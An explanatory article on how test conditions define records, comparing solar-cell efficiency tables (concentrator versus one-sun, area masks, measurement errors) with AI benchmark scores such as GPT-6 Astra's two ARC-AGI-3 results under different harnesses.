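# Separate records for separate test conditions: solar-cell efficiency tables and AI benchmark scores

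## Why does a record need its test conditions?

The results on record for solar cells and artificial intelligence (AI) models depend heavily on the test conditions. In May 2022, the record efficiency for a solar cell was 47.6% under sunlight concentrated 665 times, while a different cell held the record of 39.5% under ordinary full sunlight. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra officially scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games, with one piece of software connecting the model to the games, and 62.7% with another.

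Fraunhofer ISE, a solar research institute in Freiburg, Germany, announced its 47.6% cell as the most efficient in the world. In the same month NREL (2022), the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, announced its 39.5% cell as the most efficient of any type under standard sunlight. The announcements are consistent because each laboratory specified the light it used. Without that detail, a reader would see two world records about eight percentage points apart and couldn't tell what either means. A result's stated conditions are the test circumstances that the laboratory publishes with it. A claim is inflated if it gives a higher result than the measurement supports, or applies the result more widely than the measurement supports.

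### Solar efficiency

Efficiency is electrical power out divided by light power in. To find it, researchers hold the cell at a constant temperature under a constant light and vary the electrical load, recording the current and voltage at each step, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Performance and Efficiency* describes. Power is current times voltage, so one of those steps gives the most power. PVEducation, an online textbook, writes the efficiency η as

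$$\eta = \frac{P_{\max}}{P_{in}} = \frac{V_{OC} \times I_{SC} \times FF}{P_{in}}$$

Here V_OC is the voltage with nothing connected to the cell, and I_SC is the current with its two terminals joined directly. A cell cannot deliver both at once, so its maximum power is only a fraction of their product. That fraction is the fill factor, FF. Under 1,000 watts of light per square metre, a square cell ten centimetres on a side receives 10 watts. If it delivers 2.5 watts, its efficiency is 25%.

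The efficiency formula doesn't specify the light or the temperature, and both affect the result. Heat raises a cell's current slightly but lowers its voltage much more. Light is measured in suns, where one sun is 1,000 watts per square metre, about full midday sunlight. At 665 suns, the light power in the denominator is 665 times as large, so efficiency is higher than at one sun only if the cell's electrical output grows by more than that factor. The efficiency of the Fraunhofer cell, a concentrator cell (one made for focused direct sunlight), rose as the concentration increased to 665 suns.

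A cell's measured efficiency also depends on the mix of wavelengths in the light, so two equally bright lamps can give different results for the same cell. Silicon absorbs sunlight only up to about 1,200 nanometres, in the near infrared, while Fraunhofer ISE's cell responds up to 1,780. Testers therefore agree on a reference spectrum, a table of how much power the light carries at each wavelength. The one in general use is based on a single specified atmosphere, chosen as a reasonable yearly average for the 48 contiguous US states, according to NLR's *Reference Air Mass 1.5 Spectra*. (NLR, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, was formerly NREL.) "Air mass 1.5" means that the light has crossed one and a half times as much air as it would if the sun were directly overhead. The global version of the spectrum, used for flat panels, includes light scattered by the sky. The direct version, used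 for concentrators, leaves out most of that light because concentrator lenses cannot focus it.

The standard test conditions are one sun, the global reference spectrum and a cell temperature of 25 °C. NREL's new cell shows how much a result can depend on them. Its efficiency was 39.5% under these conditions, but 34.2% when the laboratory tested it for use on satellites, where sunlight has not passed through the atmosphere.

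A record also has to name the object under test. A cell is a single device, and a module is a finished panel made of many cells. IEEE's *Solar Panels* explains that a module is less efficient than its cells because the frame, the edges and the connections between cells take up area without producing electricity. *Solar cell efficiency tables (Version 63)*, by Green, Dunlop and colleagues, also sets different minimum areas for the two, requiring at least 1 square centimetre for a one-sun cell and 800 square centimetres for a module.

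### AI benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. A research community typically chooses this combination as a shared way of comparing models, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In ARC-AGI-3, the tasks are turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trial and error. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs. For comparison, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games.

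Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, call benchmarks informal standards because communities develop them without a standards body's drafting and approval procedures. Solar measurement, by contrast, uses a reference spectrum that is a published international standard. ARC Prize, which designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, also sets its standard test conditions.

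Those conditions include the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A language model only produces output, so in a game the harness has to press the buttons, show the model each new screen and control how much of the last hundred turns it can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

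Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than the computation used to train it. People measure it in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in dollars. A tester can influence it through a setting for reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. But the low-effort run cost more, about $38,000 compared with about $26,000, perhaps because a model makes fewer aimless moves once it has worked out a game. A complete record would therefore need both the setting and the cost. The sums are large enough to matter when comparing scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation for a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

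A hidden test set consists of tasks that the benchmark's keeper does not publish. Public tasks, and often their solutions, can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden tasks and its own testing procedure. For the previous version of the benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) distinguishes 120 private hidden tasks from 120 semi-private ones. The semi-private tasks have been sent through the commercial services used to access companies' models, so there is some risk that they have leaked. Both of Astra's scores come from a semi-private set.

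### Standard results, special results and field performance

Three quantities need separate names because much of the confusion about records comes from mistaking one for another.

Under standard conditions, the record keeper applies the same test to every entry. Penn State's *Efficiency of Conversion* explains that, for solar cells, this is meant to ensure that any difference in the results comes from the materials and design. The solar cell's 39.5% and Astra's 62.7% are both results under standard conditions.

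A result under special conditions comes from a test suited to a particular kind of entrant, such as one that uses concentrated light for a concentrator cell or lets a model use its developer's own memory features. The 47.6% and the 99.9% are results of this kind. Special conditions can still be strict and official. Concentrator cells have their own reference spectrum, and ARC Prize publishes the rules for both harnesses.

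Field performance is how well a device or model works in ordinary use, outside the standard test. Heat, dirt and shade all reduce a solar panel's field performance. An AI model's field performance depends on the tasks people give it, which rarely resemble a benchmark. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

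Standard conditions allow a fair comparison between entrants, but they are not always closer than special conditions to how a product is used in the field. A concentrator cell spends its whole working life under a lens, so a one-sun test would not reflect its normal use. Likewise, a customer whose software uses OpenAI's context-management features may work in conditions closer to the Provider Adapter than to the Standard harness.

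Solar record lists do not separate laboratory results from field results, although the same confusion leads many people to think they do. NREL's 39.5% is a laboratory rating, though New Atlas' *Quantum well solar cell clocks world record efficiency of almost 40%* described it as the highest efficiency for any solar cell "in real-world conditions". The test uses sunlight defined by a table and keeps the cell at 25 °C, whereas a panel on a roof at noon usually runs a good deal hotter. The article was right that the cells near 47% had needed highly concentrated light, and a one-sun test like NREL's is the better guide for a panel without lenses.

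The two main lists of solar-cell records distinguish flat cells from concentrators by the light used to test them. One is the Solar Cell Efficiency Tables, which pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports have reached Version 68 after 33 years. The other is a chart of research cells that NLR maintains. For new entries of either kind, the notes to NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* require confirmation by a recognised test laboratory and a reference temperature of 25 °C. The concentrator record, like the one-sun record, is a laboratory result. Fraunhofer ISE both made and measured the 47.6% cell, according to pv magazine Australia (2022). Green and colleagues list some concentrator modules that were tested in real sunlight, under the spectrum prevailing at the time, but the testers then converted the results to 1,000 watts per square metre and 25 °C. These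 results are still standardised ratings and don't show what a module delivers over a year of weather.

### Four kinds of inflated claim

A claim about a record can be wrong because of how the measurement was made. In solar work, it is easy to get the area wrong. A cell of 1 square centimetre receives a tenth of a watt under one sun, and if it delivers 0.025 watts, its efficiency is 25%. A tester who leaves out the tenth of the surface that lies under metal contacts gets 27.8% from the same cell and the same current. The efficiency tables exclude results that count only a cell's "active area". In AI, Eriksson and colleagues point to an earlier survey that found wrong answer keys, contaminated data (test material that a model has already met in training) and small differences in how testers implement the same benchmark. Contamination usually raises a score, but not all of these problems do.

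Other claims are based on a sound measurement but leave out a test condition. "A solar cell with 47.6% efficiency" is true of the Fraunhofer device, but most readers will assume it was measured in ordinary sunlight. The launch text in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a sentence that does not name the harness. The score is genuine, but someone who reads only that sentence cannot know that the model has another official score, 37 points lower.

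Comparing scores from different test conditions can mislead readers about the size of a difference. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The Next Web, which acknowledged that it had printed the comparison too, pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so it is still far ahead, but by 54.9 percentage points rather than 92.1. Labels alone would not have prevented this error, since a writer can name both harnesses correctly and still subtract one score from the other.

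The last kind of inflation is treating a test result as if it described ordinary use, as New Atlas did with "real-world conditions". This is more tempting in AI because of the tests' names. The "AGI" in ARC-AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation considers Astra's results a major milestone but says it is not claiming the model is AGI. Even when the model, the harness and the cost are all correctly stated, a score of 99.9% does not mean the model is 99.9% of the way to general intelligence.

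These errors need different remedies. An independent laboratory can catch a wrong cell area, but it can't control a headline written a month later. Separate lists for each set of test conditions seem best suited to preventing missing conditions and mismatched comparisons. The following sections cover which of the four kinds of error such lists can actually prevent.

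## How do solar record lists separate concentrated light from ordinary sunlight?

The Solar Cell Efficiency Tables list devices for concentrated light in a separate table, with their own reference spectrum and way of counting the incoming light. The US chart of best research cells plots both kinds of device on one graph with different symbols. Subtracting one kind of record from the other is a mistake, because the 47.6% concentrator record is a share of direct sunlight only, while the 39.5% one-sun record is a share of all sunlight, including light scattered by the sky. As a share of all sunlight, the concentrator record is about 41.6%, which reduces the gap from about eight percentage points to about two.

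### Six tables, updated twice a year

Martin Green of the University of New South Wales leads the international group that has published the tables every six months since January 1993. They appeared in *Progress in Photovoltaics* through *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 67)*, by Green, Dunlop and colleagues (2026). Version 68 came out in the July 2026 issue of the energy research journal *Joule*, where it is free to read. According to pv magazine, the group will keep its January and July schedule, so Version 69 is due in January 2027.

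Each new version of the tables changes only some of the entries. Version 68 has 21 new results, but an unbeaten result can stay for decades. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)*, by Green, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), still includes a silicon concentrator module from 1989. Old and new entries are comparable only if the test stays the same or somebody corrects for the change. After the International Electrotechnical Commission issued a new edition of its reference spectrum in 2008, Version 33 updated the tables' results to that spectrum.

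Version 66 has six tables, which sort devices partly by their number of junctions. A junction is the boundary between two semiconductor layers where a cell separates electric charges and so produces a voltage. Each junction responds only to light above a certain energy, its bandgap, and wastes any energy beyond that. A multi-junction cell stacks several junctions with different bandgaps, so that each converts the part of the spectrum it can use most efficiently.

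| What the table lists | Light used in the test | Highest efficiency in Version 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-junction cells | One sun, global spectrum | 29.1% (gallium arsenide) |
| Notable exceptions among single-junction cells | One sun, global spectrum | 27.3% (perovskite, 0.1 cm²) |
| High-bandgap cells | One sun, global spectrum | 24.2% (perovskite) |
| Multi-junction cells | One sun, global spectrum | 38.8% (five junctions); 39.5% as a notable exception |
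| Modules | One sun, global spectrum | 32.65% (three junctions); 33.7% as a notable exception |
| Concentrator cells and modules | Stated number of suns, direct spectrum | 47.6% (four junctions, 665 suns) |

The high-bandgap table was new in Version 66. Its cells could serve as the top layer of a tandem, a stack of two cells made from different materials, though they aren't the most efficient on their own. Most tandem research uses perovskites, a family of crystals that work well as thin films but tend to degrade. Green and his co-authors hope a separate table will draw attention to more stable alternatives.

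Notable exceptions are confirmed results that don't meet the requirements for a class record but that the authors think will interest researchers. The single-junction list has room for about a dozen, and the authors vote on which to include. The tables for multi-junction cells, modules and concentrators each end with a few exceptions. NREL's 39.5% cell, the most efficient one-sun cell, is listed as an exception because its area is 0.242 square centimetres, about a quarter of the minimum for a class record. The class record for one-sun multi-junction cells in Version 66 is 38.8%, from a five-junction cell that the American company Spectrolab made and NREL measured in 2013.

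### What a result needs to get in

The most important requirement is an independent measurement by a test centre on the group's published list. Green called independent certification "central to this benchmarking" in a statement from the Australian Centre for Advanced Photovoltaics about Version 67. However, the footnotes mark many entries, including the 47.6% and the 39.5%, as measured by the maker's own institute.

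A device also has to meet a minimum area, which is 1 square centimetre for a one-sun cell, 200 for a submodule (a group of connected cells smaller than a full module) and 800 for a module. Concentrator cells and one-sun notable exceptions need only 0.05. The Fraunhofer ISE cell, a chip about two millimetres on a side, has an area of 0.0452 square centimetres, which is slightly below that minimum but rounds up to it.

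The size rules exist because researchers can often make a tiny cell that is more efficient than any larger one. In Version 66, the best perovskite cell of 0.1 square centimetres reached 27.3%, and the best of 1 square centimetre reached 26.9%. Green and colleagues found this striking because the gap had been much larger. They also note that government research programmes generally set their efficiency targets for cells of at least 1 square centimetre. Version 68 lists a 28.0% perovskite cell of only 0.05 square centimetres, which almost matches the best large silicon cell. But its best large perovskite module, at 0.72 square metres, reaches 19.3%, compared with 26.4% for the record silicon module. Someone who saw only the two cell records could wrongly conclude that perovskite panels had caught up with silicon ones.

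Each entry lists the area, the test centre, the test date and an uncertainty. Since Version 36, the group has also published, where it can, a curve showing how well each new cell responds to each wavelength. It added curves of current against voltage in Version 38. Other researchers can use these curves to check a result. For example, they can multiply the response curve by the reference spectrum, add up the current over all wavelengths, and compare the total with the current in the table.

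### How a mask changes the area

The light power in the efficiency formula depends on which area the tester counts, and the tables allow three definitions. Total area is the area of the whole device. Aperture area is the opening of a mask that lets light reach only part of the device, and that part contains all the essential components, including the metal lines that collect current. Designated illumination area is also a mask opening, but some of the contacts may lie outside it.

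The mask must have one simple opening, such as a square or a circle. A mask with many openings could cover the metal lines and effectively produce an "active area" figure, which the tables exclude.

LONGi, a large Chinese solar manufacturer, holds the silicon records under two of these definitions. In Version 68, its best masked cell is 28.1% efficient over 140 square centimetres, and its best unmasked cell is 27.8% efficient. All the contacts are on the back of these cells, so the mask has no metal to hide on the front and shades the edges instead. Charges that light frees near a cut edge are more likely to recombine, and so be lost, before they reach a contact. This loss reduces the measured efficiency less when the edge is dark and the tester leaves it out of the area.

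The two results come from different cells, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points doesn't isolate the mask's effect. The same is true of the pair in Version 66, where LONGi had 27.8% masked and 27.4% unmasked. But the pairs show how easily a missing area definition can mislead. "LONGi's 27.8% silicon cell" could mean a masked cell from January 2025 or the unmasked record of 2026, which is the greater achievement.

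The better definition depends on which cells are being compared. Green told pv magazine that masking allows a more direct comparison with other types of cell, for which it is routine or even necessary for an accurate result. He considers total area more sensible for comparing silicon cell designs, since some lose more performance at the edges than others. Green and colleagues similarly describe unmasked results as actual efficiency and masked results as potential efficiency.

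Version 66 therefore introduced a rule that large silicon cells can enter the list of notable exceptions only with a total-area result. The rule removed a 27.3% LONGi cell from the list and kept out two new masked results, 26.7% and 27.1%, from Jinko Solar, another Chinese manufacturer. A Jinko cell with 26.4% over its total area qualified. The group also corrected an earlier entry of 25.9%, which it had labelled as total area although the tester had used a mask.

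### Both kinds on one chart

NLR's chart of best research cells shows much of the same information in a single picture. It plots efficiency against the year, from 1976 to the present, with about 28 coloured symbols for different types of cell. The types fall into five families: multi-junction cells, single-junction gallium arsenide cells, crystalline silicon cells, thin films and emerging technologies. Concentrator cells share the chart with the other cells but have their own symbols within these families. A flag at the right-hand edge gives the latest record for each type.

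The measurement rules for NLR's chart resemble those of the efficiency tables, including the two reference spectra. NLR accepts either the total area or an area defined by an aperture. Its explanatory notes mention no minimum size, so the tables may list a record from the chart only as a notable exception.

The chart is better for seeing how fast a technology has improved over fifty years, but worse for comparing concentrators with flat cells, because both share one vertical axis. Part of the vertical gap between a concentrator symbol and a one-sun symbol comes from how laboratories count the light, although the whole gap looks like a difference in efficiency. The symbols show that the test conditions differ, but not how much the difference matters.

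### Why concentration raises efficiency

Some of the difference in efficiency is physical. Under X suns, a cell receives X times as much light and produces about X times as much current. These two changes cancel out in the efficiency formula, so the gain comes from the higher voltage.

The voltage of an ideal junction with nothing connected to it is

$$V_{OC} \approx \frac{kT}{q}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_L}{I_0}\right)$$

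where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. I_L is the current that the light generates, and I_0 is a tiny leakage current that depends on the material and the temperature. At 25 °C, kT/q is about 0.0257 volts. Multiplying the light by X multiplies I_L by X, and the logarithm turns that into an addition:

$$V_{OC}(X) \approx V_{OC}(1) + \frac{kT}{q}\,\ln X$$

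At 665 suns, ln X is 6.5, so each junction gains about 0.17 volts. A four-junction cell like Fraunhofer ISE's has its junctions in series, and their voltages add up to a total gain of about 0.67 volts. If the fill factor stays the same, the efficiency rises in proportion to the voltage:

$$\eta(X) \approx \eta(1)\left(1 + \frac{(kT/q)\ln X}{V_{OC}(1)}\right)$$

Voltage rises logarithmically with concentration, so going from 1 sun to 10 adds about 0.06 volts per junction, as does going from 10 to 100.

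Gallium arsenide allows a rough check of the formula. The one-sun record in Version 66 is 29.1%, from a cell with a voltage of 1.127 volts. At 61 suns the formula adds 0.106 volts, or 9.4%, which would raise the efficiency to 31.8%. The concentrator record, set at 61 suns, is 30.8 ± 1.9%. The two cells came from different makers, but the ideal formula is about right.

Concentration is therefore a way to exceed the Shockley–Queisser limit, the maximum theoretical efficiency of a single-junction cell under ordinary sunlight. In *Hybrid Perovskites*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) considered concentration as an alternative to stacking junctions in perovskite cells and calculated how performance would change with the number of suns.

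Electrical resistance limits how much a real cell can gain from concentrated light. The power lost to resistance grows with the square of the current, while the power output grows only a little faster than the current. The share lost therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of suns. A cell that loses 0.01% of its output at one sun would lose about 6.7% at 665 suns. This loss appears as a lower fill factor. *Ultra-High Concentration Vertical Homo-Multijunction Solar Cells for CubeSats and Terrestrial Applications* describes the overall result as a balance that depends on a cell's design and materials.

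Each design therefore has its own best concentration. Fraunhofer ISE set its record at 665 suns, while NREL's best six-junction cell reached its record of 47.1% at 143 suns. Concentrator records are not always higher than one-sun records. In Version 66, the concentrator record for silicon is 27.6%, at 92 suns, slightly below the one-sun record of 27.8%. The concentrator result dates from 2004, and ordinary silicon cells have improved a great deal since then.

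The benefit of concentration is also partly economic, because a concentrator needs far less of the expensive semiconductor to produce the same power. At 665 suns, Fraunhofer ISE's two-millimetre chip receives about 3 watts of light and delivers about 1.4 watts of electricity. A one-sun cell of the same size with an efficiency of 39.5% would deliver less than 0.002 watts. However, a concentrator also needs a lens and a mount that follows the sun.

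### A different amount of light in the denominator

The rest of the difference between the two records comes from which light the efficiency calculation includes. A flat cell's efficiency is its electrical output divided by all the light that reaches it, both the direct beam and the diffuse light scattered by the air. Lenses focus only the direct beam, so a concentrator's efficiency is by convention its output divided by that beam alone. In the concentrator table, "one sun" means 1,000 watts per square metre of direct light.

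For a comparison with flat cells, Green and colleagues give a conversion factor, which they estimate at 0.8746. Multiplying a concentrator's efficiency by this factor gives its share of all the sunlight, which they call thermodynamic efficiency. For Fraunhofer ISE's cell the calculation is

$$47.6\% \times 0.8746 \approx 41.6\%$$

The factor means that every 1,000 watts of direct light comes with about 143 watts of diffuse light. Suppose a lossless lens with an area of one square metre faces the sun and sends 1,000 watts of direct light to the cells, which turn it into 476 watts of electricity. That is 41.6% of the 1,143 watts that fell on the lens. A flat array with an efficiency of 39.5% would turn the same 1,143 watts into about 451 watts of electricity.

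NREL's six-junction cells show the effect within one design. NREL made one version for ordinary sunlight and another, with slightly different bandgaps, for concentrated light. The one-sun cell has an efficiency of 39.2% and the concentrator cell has 47.1% at 143 suns, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. After conversion, the concentrator figure is 41.2% and the difference is 2.0 points.

| Cell | Listed efficiency | Share of all sunlight |
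|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer ISE, four junctions, 665 suns | 47.6 ± 2.6% | 41.6% |
| NREL, six junctions, 143 suns | 47.1 ± 2.6% | 41.2% |
| NREL, three junctions, one sun | 39.5 ± 0.5% | 39.5% |
| NREL, six junctions, one sun | 39.2 ± 3.2% | 39.2% |
| NREL, gallium arsenide, 61 suns | 30.8 ± 1.9% | 26.9% |
| Alta Devices, gallium arsenide, one sun | 29.1 ± 0.6% | 29.1% |

For gallium arsenide, converting the listed efficiencies to shares of all sunlight reverses the order. The concentrator cell leads by 1.7 points before the conversion and trails by 2.2 points after it. A concentrator cell's efficiency has to rise by about 14% to make up for the diffuse light it cannot use. By the ideal voltage formula, gallium arsenide would need roughly 540 suns to gain that much, even with no loss to resistance.

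The pattern is similar for modules. The best concentrator module in Version 66, from the French company Soitec, has an efficiency of 38.9%, or 34.0% when converted to a share of all sunlight. Version 68 includes a 34.4% module for ordinary sunlight, made by Fraunhofer ISE with two partners, and pv magazine's account of that version mentions no new concentrator record. The concentrator module is still well ahead on listed efficiency, but the two are practically level after the conversion.

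Even within the concentrator table, not every figure uses the same denominator. One entry, a hybrid module, combines concentrator cells with ordinary silicon cells that catch the diffuse light. Since it uses all the sunlight, the table gives its thermodynamic efficiency, 34.2%. This can't be compared directly with the 38.9% listed for Soitec's module, which a footnote explains is equivalent to 34.0% on that basis.

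The direct-light convention is reasonable for comparing concentrators, because none can focus diffuse light. It also suits someone planning a desert solar plant, who will want to know how much direct light the site gets. The conversion is for comparisons with flat cells, and it is only an estimate for a clear reference sky. In hazy places more of the light is diffuse, so a concentrator would do worse than this estimate.

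### Records too close to rank

Even among concentrator cells, it is uncertain which is the most efficient. Fraunhofer ISE holds the record at 47.6%, half a percentage point above NREL's 47.1%, but each figure has an uncertainty of 2.6 percentage points in either direction. Each institute also measured its own cell.

Converting the figures narrows the lead over one-sun cells in the same way. The Fraunhofer result's uncertainty shrinks proportionally, to about 2.3 points, so the cell turns between 39.4% and 43.9% of all sunlight into electricity. NREL's 39.5% cell has a range of 39.0% to 40.0%. The concentrator is probably ahead, but the ranges overlap slightly.

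The newest one-sun records came after Version 68. In July 2026 LONGi announced a silicon–perovskite tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5% (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). The European Solar Test Installation certified the result, which beats the 35.2% in Version 68. In September the company announced a silicon cell with an efficiency of 28.29% (Casey, 2026, *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*). A reader would need to know whether the tester masked that cell to compare it with the two silicon records in Version 68.

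LONGi's silicon records improve by much less than the usual measurement uncertainty. LONGi (2026) reported 28.04% in January and 28.13% in April, and the September cell added another 0.16 points. In Version 66, the uncertainty for a LONGi cell of this type was 0.4 points. The order of these records may still be right. The German institute ISFH certified both the April and September cells, and an equipment error that shifted both results equally would not change which was higher. The concentrator results come from two different laboratories, Fraunhofer ISE and NREL, whose errors may differ.

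## Have separate lists kept solar claims honest?

Separate lists have kept records under concentrated light apart from records under ordinary sunlight ("one sun"), but they can't correct bad measurements. The best-documented errors come from one-sun tests of organic, dye-sensitised and perovskite cells. Independent measurement offers better protection, but very few published cells receive it. News reports about NREL's 47.1% concentrator cell did mention the concentrated light, though sometimes far below the headline.

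### Wrong efficiencies in scientific journals

Organic solar cells use carbon-based materials instead of silicon. In 2007, Dennler and colleagues warned that new "world record" efficiencies for these cells were appearing almost every month. They thought research groups were outdoing each other's claims and damaging the field's reputation, according to Innovations Report's *Leading Experts In Organic Solar Cells Say The Field Is Being Damaged*. In 2008, the editors of a leading solar journal complained that some published efficiencies were higher than thermodynamics allows (Smestad, Krebs and colleagues, *Reporting solar cell efficiencies in Solar Energy Materials and Solar Cells*).

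The complaints continued in 2012, when Snaith, in *The perils of solar cell efficiency measurements*, blamed "ignorance and negligence" for frequent errors and noted that several journals had published invalid results. In 2014, Zimmermann, Ehrenreich and colleagues warned in *Erroneous efficiency reports harm organic solar cell research* that inconsistent data threatened progress in organic and organic-inorganic hybrid cells.

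Organic tandem cells are especially hard to measure. Their two junctions are usually connected in series, so the weaker one limits the current, and a lamp with slightly the wrong mix of colours can change which one that is. *Characterization of tandem organic solar cells* (2015), a survey of papers from January 2009 to September 2014, found that 96% of the published efficiencies came from measurements that did not follow the required procedure. The share of inflated results may be much lower, because a measurement that departs from the procedure can still be roughly right. But these papers all appeared after the 2008 editorial, so published advice had not been enough to make researchers follow the procedure.

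Keith Emery, who set up NREL's laboratory for measuring solar cells, said that most mistakes a researcher would make raise the measured efficiency (Solar Daily, 2016, *Claims for solar cell efficiency put to test at NREL*), whereas random errors would make some results too high and others too low. An NREL talk, *How [NOT] to Measure a Solar Cell to Get the Highest Efficiency*, covered ways to "measure" 50% efficiency on a thin-film cell. *A systematic discrepancy between the short circuit current and the integrated quantum efficiency* (Saliba, Unger and colleagues, 2023) suggests that researchers also have little incentive to recheck a calibration if the corrected result would be lower and harder to publish.

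### How a measurement goes wrong

One common error is to test a small cell without a mask. Light that falls just outside the counted area can still reach the absorbing material and add to the current, which inflates the calculated efficiency. Suppose a square cell also collects light from a strip 0.2 millimetres wide just outside its edges. The strip adds about 8% to the light collected if the cell's area is 1 square centimetre, and about 17% if it is a quarter of a square centimetre. In the smaller cell, a true efficiency of 10% would be measured as 11.7%. Smestad and his fellow editors recommended a minimum area of 0.4 square centimetres, partly because small areas often lead to large errors.

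Another error comes from the lamp. Testers often set its brightness with a photodiode, a small light sensor that responds only to certain wavelengths, so two lamps with very different spectra can give the same reading. Suppose a cell can use 50% of the power in the reference spectrum but 60% of the power in the lamp's light. At the same total brightness, its current will be roughly 20% too high, and a cell that is 10% efficient will appear to be about 12% efficient. The 2008 editorial therefore warned authors that stating that a lamp delivers 1,000 watts per square metre isn't enough.

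Outdoor solar cells have an agreed spectrum and brightness for testing, unlike indoor cells, which run on artificial light. Research on indoor cells suggests how much results can vary when laboratories use different tests. *Validating and comparing reported indoor photovoltaic performance* found that many publications followed no standard protocol, and that differences in equipment could account for up to 17.3% imprecision when comparing results between publications.

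The measured efficiency of a perovskite cell may also depend on whether the tester sweeps the voltage up or down, and how fast, because charged atoms inside the crystal can move during the sweep. This effect is called hysteresis. One cell in *Fabrication and Properties of High-Efficiency Perovskite/PCBM Organic Solar Cells* had an efficiency of 12.04% in one direction and 11.52% in the other. A researcher who reported only the better sweep would claim an efficiency about 4.5% higher than the other sweep gave.

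The effect can be much larger between laboratories. *How reliable are efficiency measurements of perovskite solar cells* compares measurements of the same technology by two accredited and eight research laboratories. Their results varied almost ten times as much for a slowly responding perovskite cell as for a silicon control cell. Stating the light and temperature is enough to make most silicon results comparable, but it would not have removed this variation.

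### What journals began to require

Smestad and colleagues introduced stricter rules for their own journal in 2008. Authors who reported an efficiency above 2.5% had to describe how an independent laboratory had verified it. If they couldn't send the cell away, they had to check their equipment with a suitable calibrated device. Above 5%, the measurement had to be traceable to a certified laboratory that specialises in solar cells. At the time, 5% was a significant result for an organic cell, though these thresholds seem low today. Smestad (2024) recalls that the editors took advice from Emery and his collaborators and the journal published an expanded version of the rules in 2015.

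The editorial also included a simple plausibility check. In an ordinary solar cell, each particle of light can release at most one electron into the circuit, so the number of usable particles in sunlight sets a maximum current. For a material that absorbs light up to a wavelength of 650 nanometres, the maximum is 16.8 milliamps per square centimetre under the global spectrum. A paper that reports 18 for such a cell must contain a mistake, which a reviewer can spot without testing the cell.

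Authors and reviewers have not always caught such errors. Saliba and colleagues analysed a database of more than 42,000 perovskite cells from papers published up to spring 2020. Some of the highest currents in it approach or exceed the theoretical limit.

Other publishers later adopted checklists. Those used by the Nature journals and *Energy & Environmental Science* ask whether a perovskite paper compares the current from the voltage sweep with the current from a test of the cell's response at each wavelength. Readers of the efficiency tables can make the same check with the published curves, and a large difference between the two currents suggests an error.

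However, Saliba and colleagues found that the two currents reported in perovskite papers usually differ in the same direction. The voltage sweep gave the higher current in 83% of the 5,575 cells with both measurements. The average difference was about 4%, enough to turn an efficiency of 19.2% into 20%. This difference hardly changed over almost a decade, although one would expect measurement errors to shrink as laboratories gain experience.

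Saliba and colleagues think the difference between the two currents probably comes from the perovskite itself, so it may not be evidence that checklists failed. The voltage sweep uses bright light, while the wavelength test often uses much dimmer light, and the material may behave differently under the two. A smaller study in 2020 had also found the gap in cells with external certification, although it was not always clear that both measurements came from the same device. If the cause is physical, a checklist based on the two currents being equal is slightly wrong, and an author whose currents always match may have made an error in one of them.

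Saliba and colleagues would prefer researchers to report the stabilised efficiency, which is measured while the cell is held at its point of maximum power. For the 3,367 cells with both figures, the stabilised efficiency was typically 2.4% lower, in relative terms, than the efficiency from the sweep. A cell measured at 20% in the sweep would therefore typically stabilise at about 19.5%.

### Did the rules reduce inflated claims?

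No published study appears to have compared error rates before and after a journal introduced a checklist, or systematically compared certified and uncertified efficiencies for otherwise similar cells. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications*, a review that covers solar-cell databases among other subjects, asserts that erroneous claims became less frequent once major publishers had rules. It describes results for perovskites as more reliable than older results for dye-sensitised cells, which absorb light with a dye, because perovskite research developed after the rules were in place. This is plausible, but the review gives no error counts for either period.

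Researchers are more likely to send their best cells for certification, so certified cells could have a higher average efficiency than uncertified ones even if certification removed a great deal of inflation. A fair test would therefore compare each laboratory's own measurement with the certified result for the same cell.

Most perovskite efficiencies in the literature have no certificate. *Certified perovskite device data* (Ma and Guo, 2020) collected 69 independently certified cells from 63 publications between 2013 and 2020. The database that Saliba and colleagues used has more than 600 times as many cells from roughly the same period, though the ratio is not an exact certification rate because the two collections had different purposes.

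Martin Green of the efficiency tables said that even some leading groups still did not seek independent verification. Only some journals insisted on it. Cost does not fully explain why groups went without it. Emery told Chemistry World, in *Testing procedures and device instability mean performance may be inflated*, that he did not charge research groups for testing and was willing to accommodate unstable cells.

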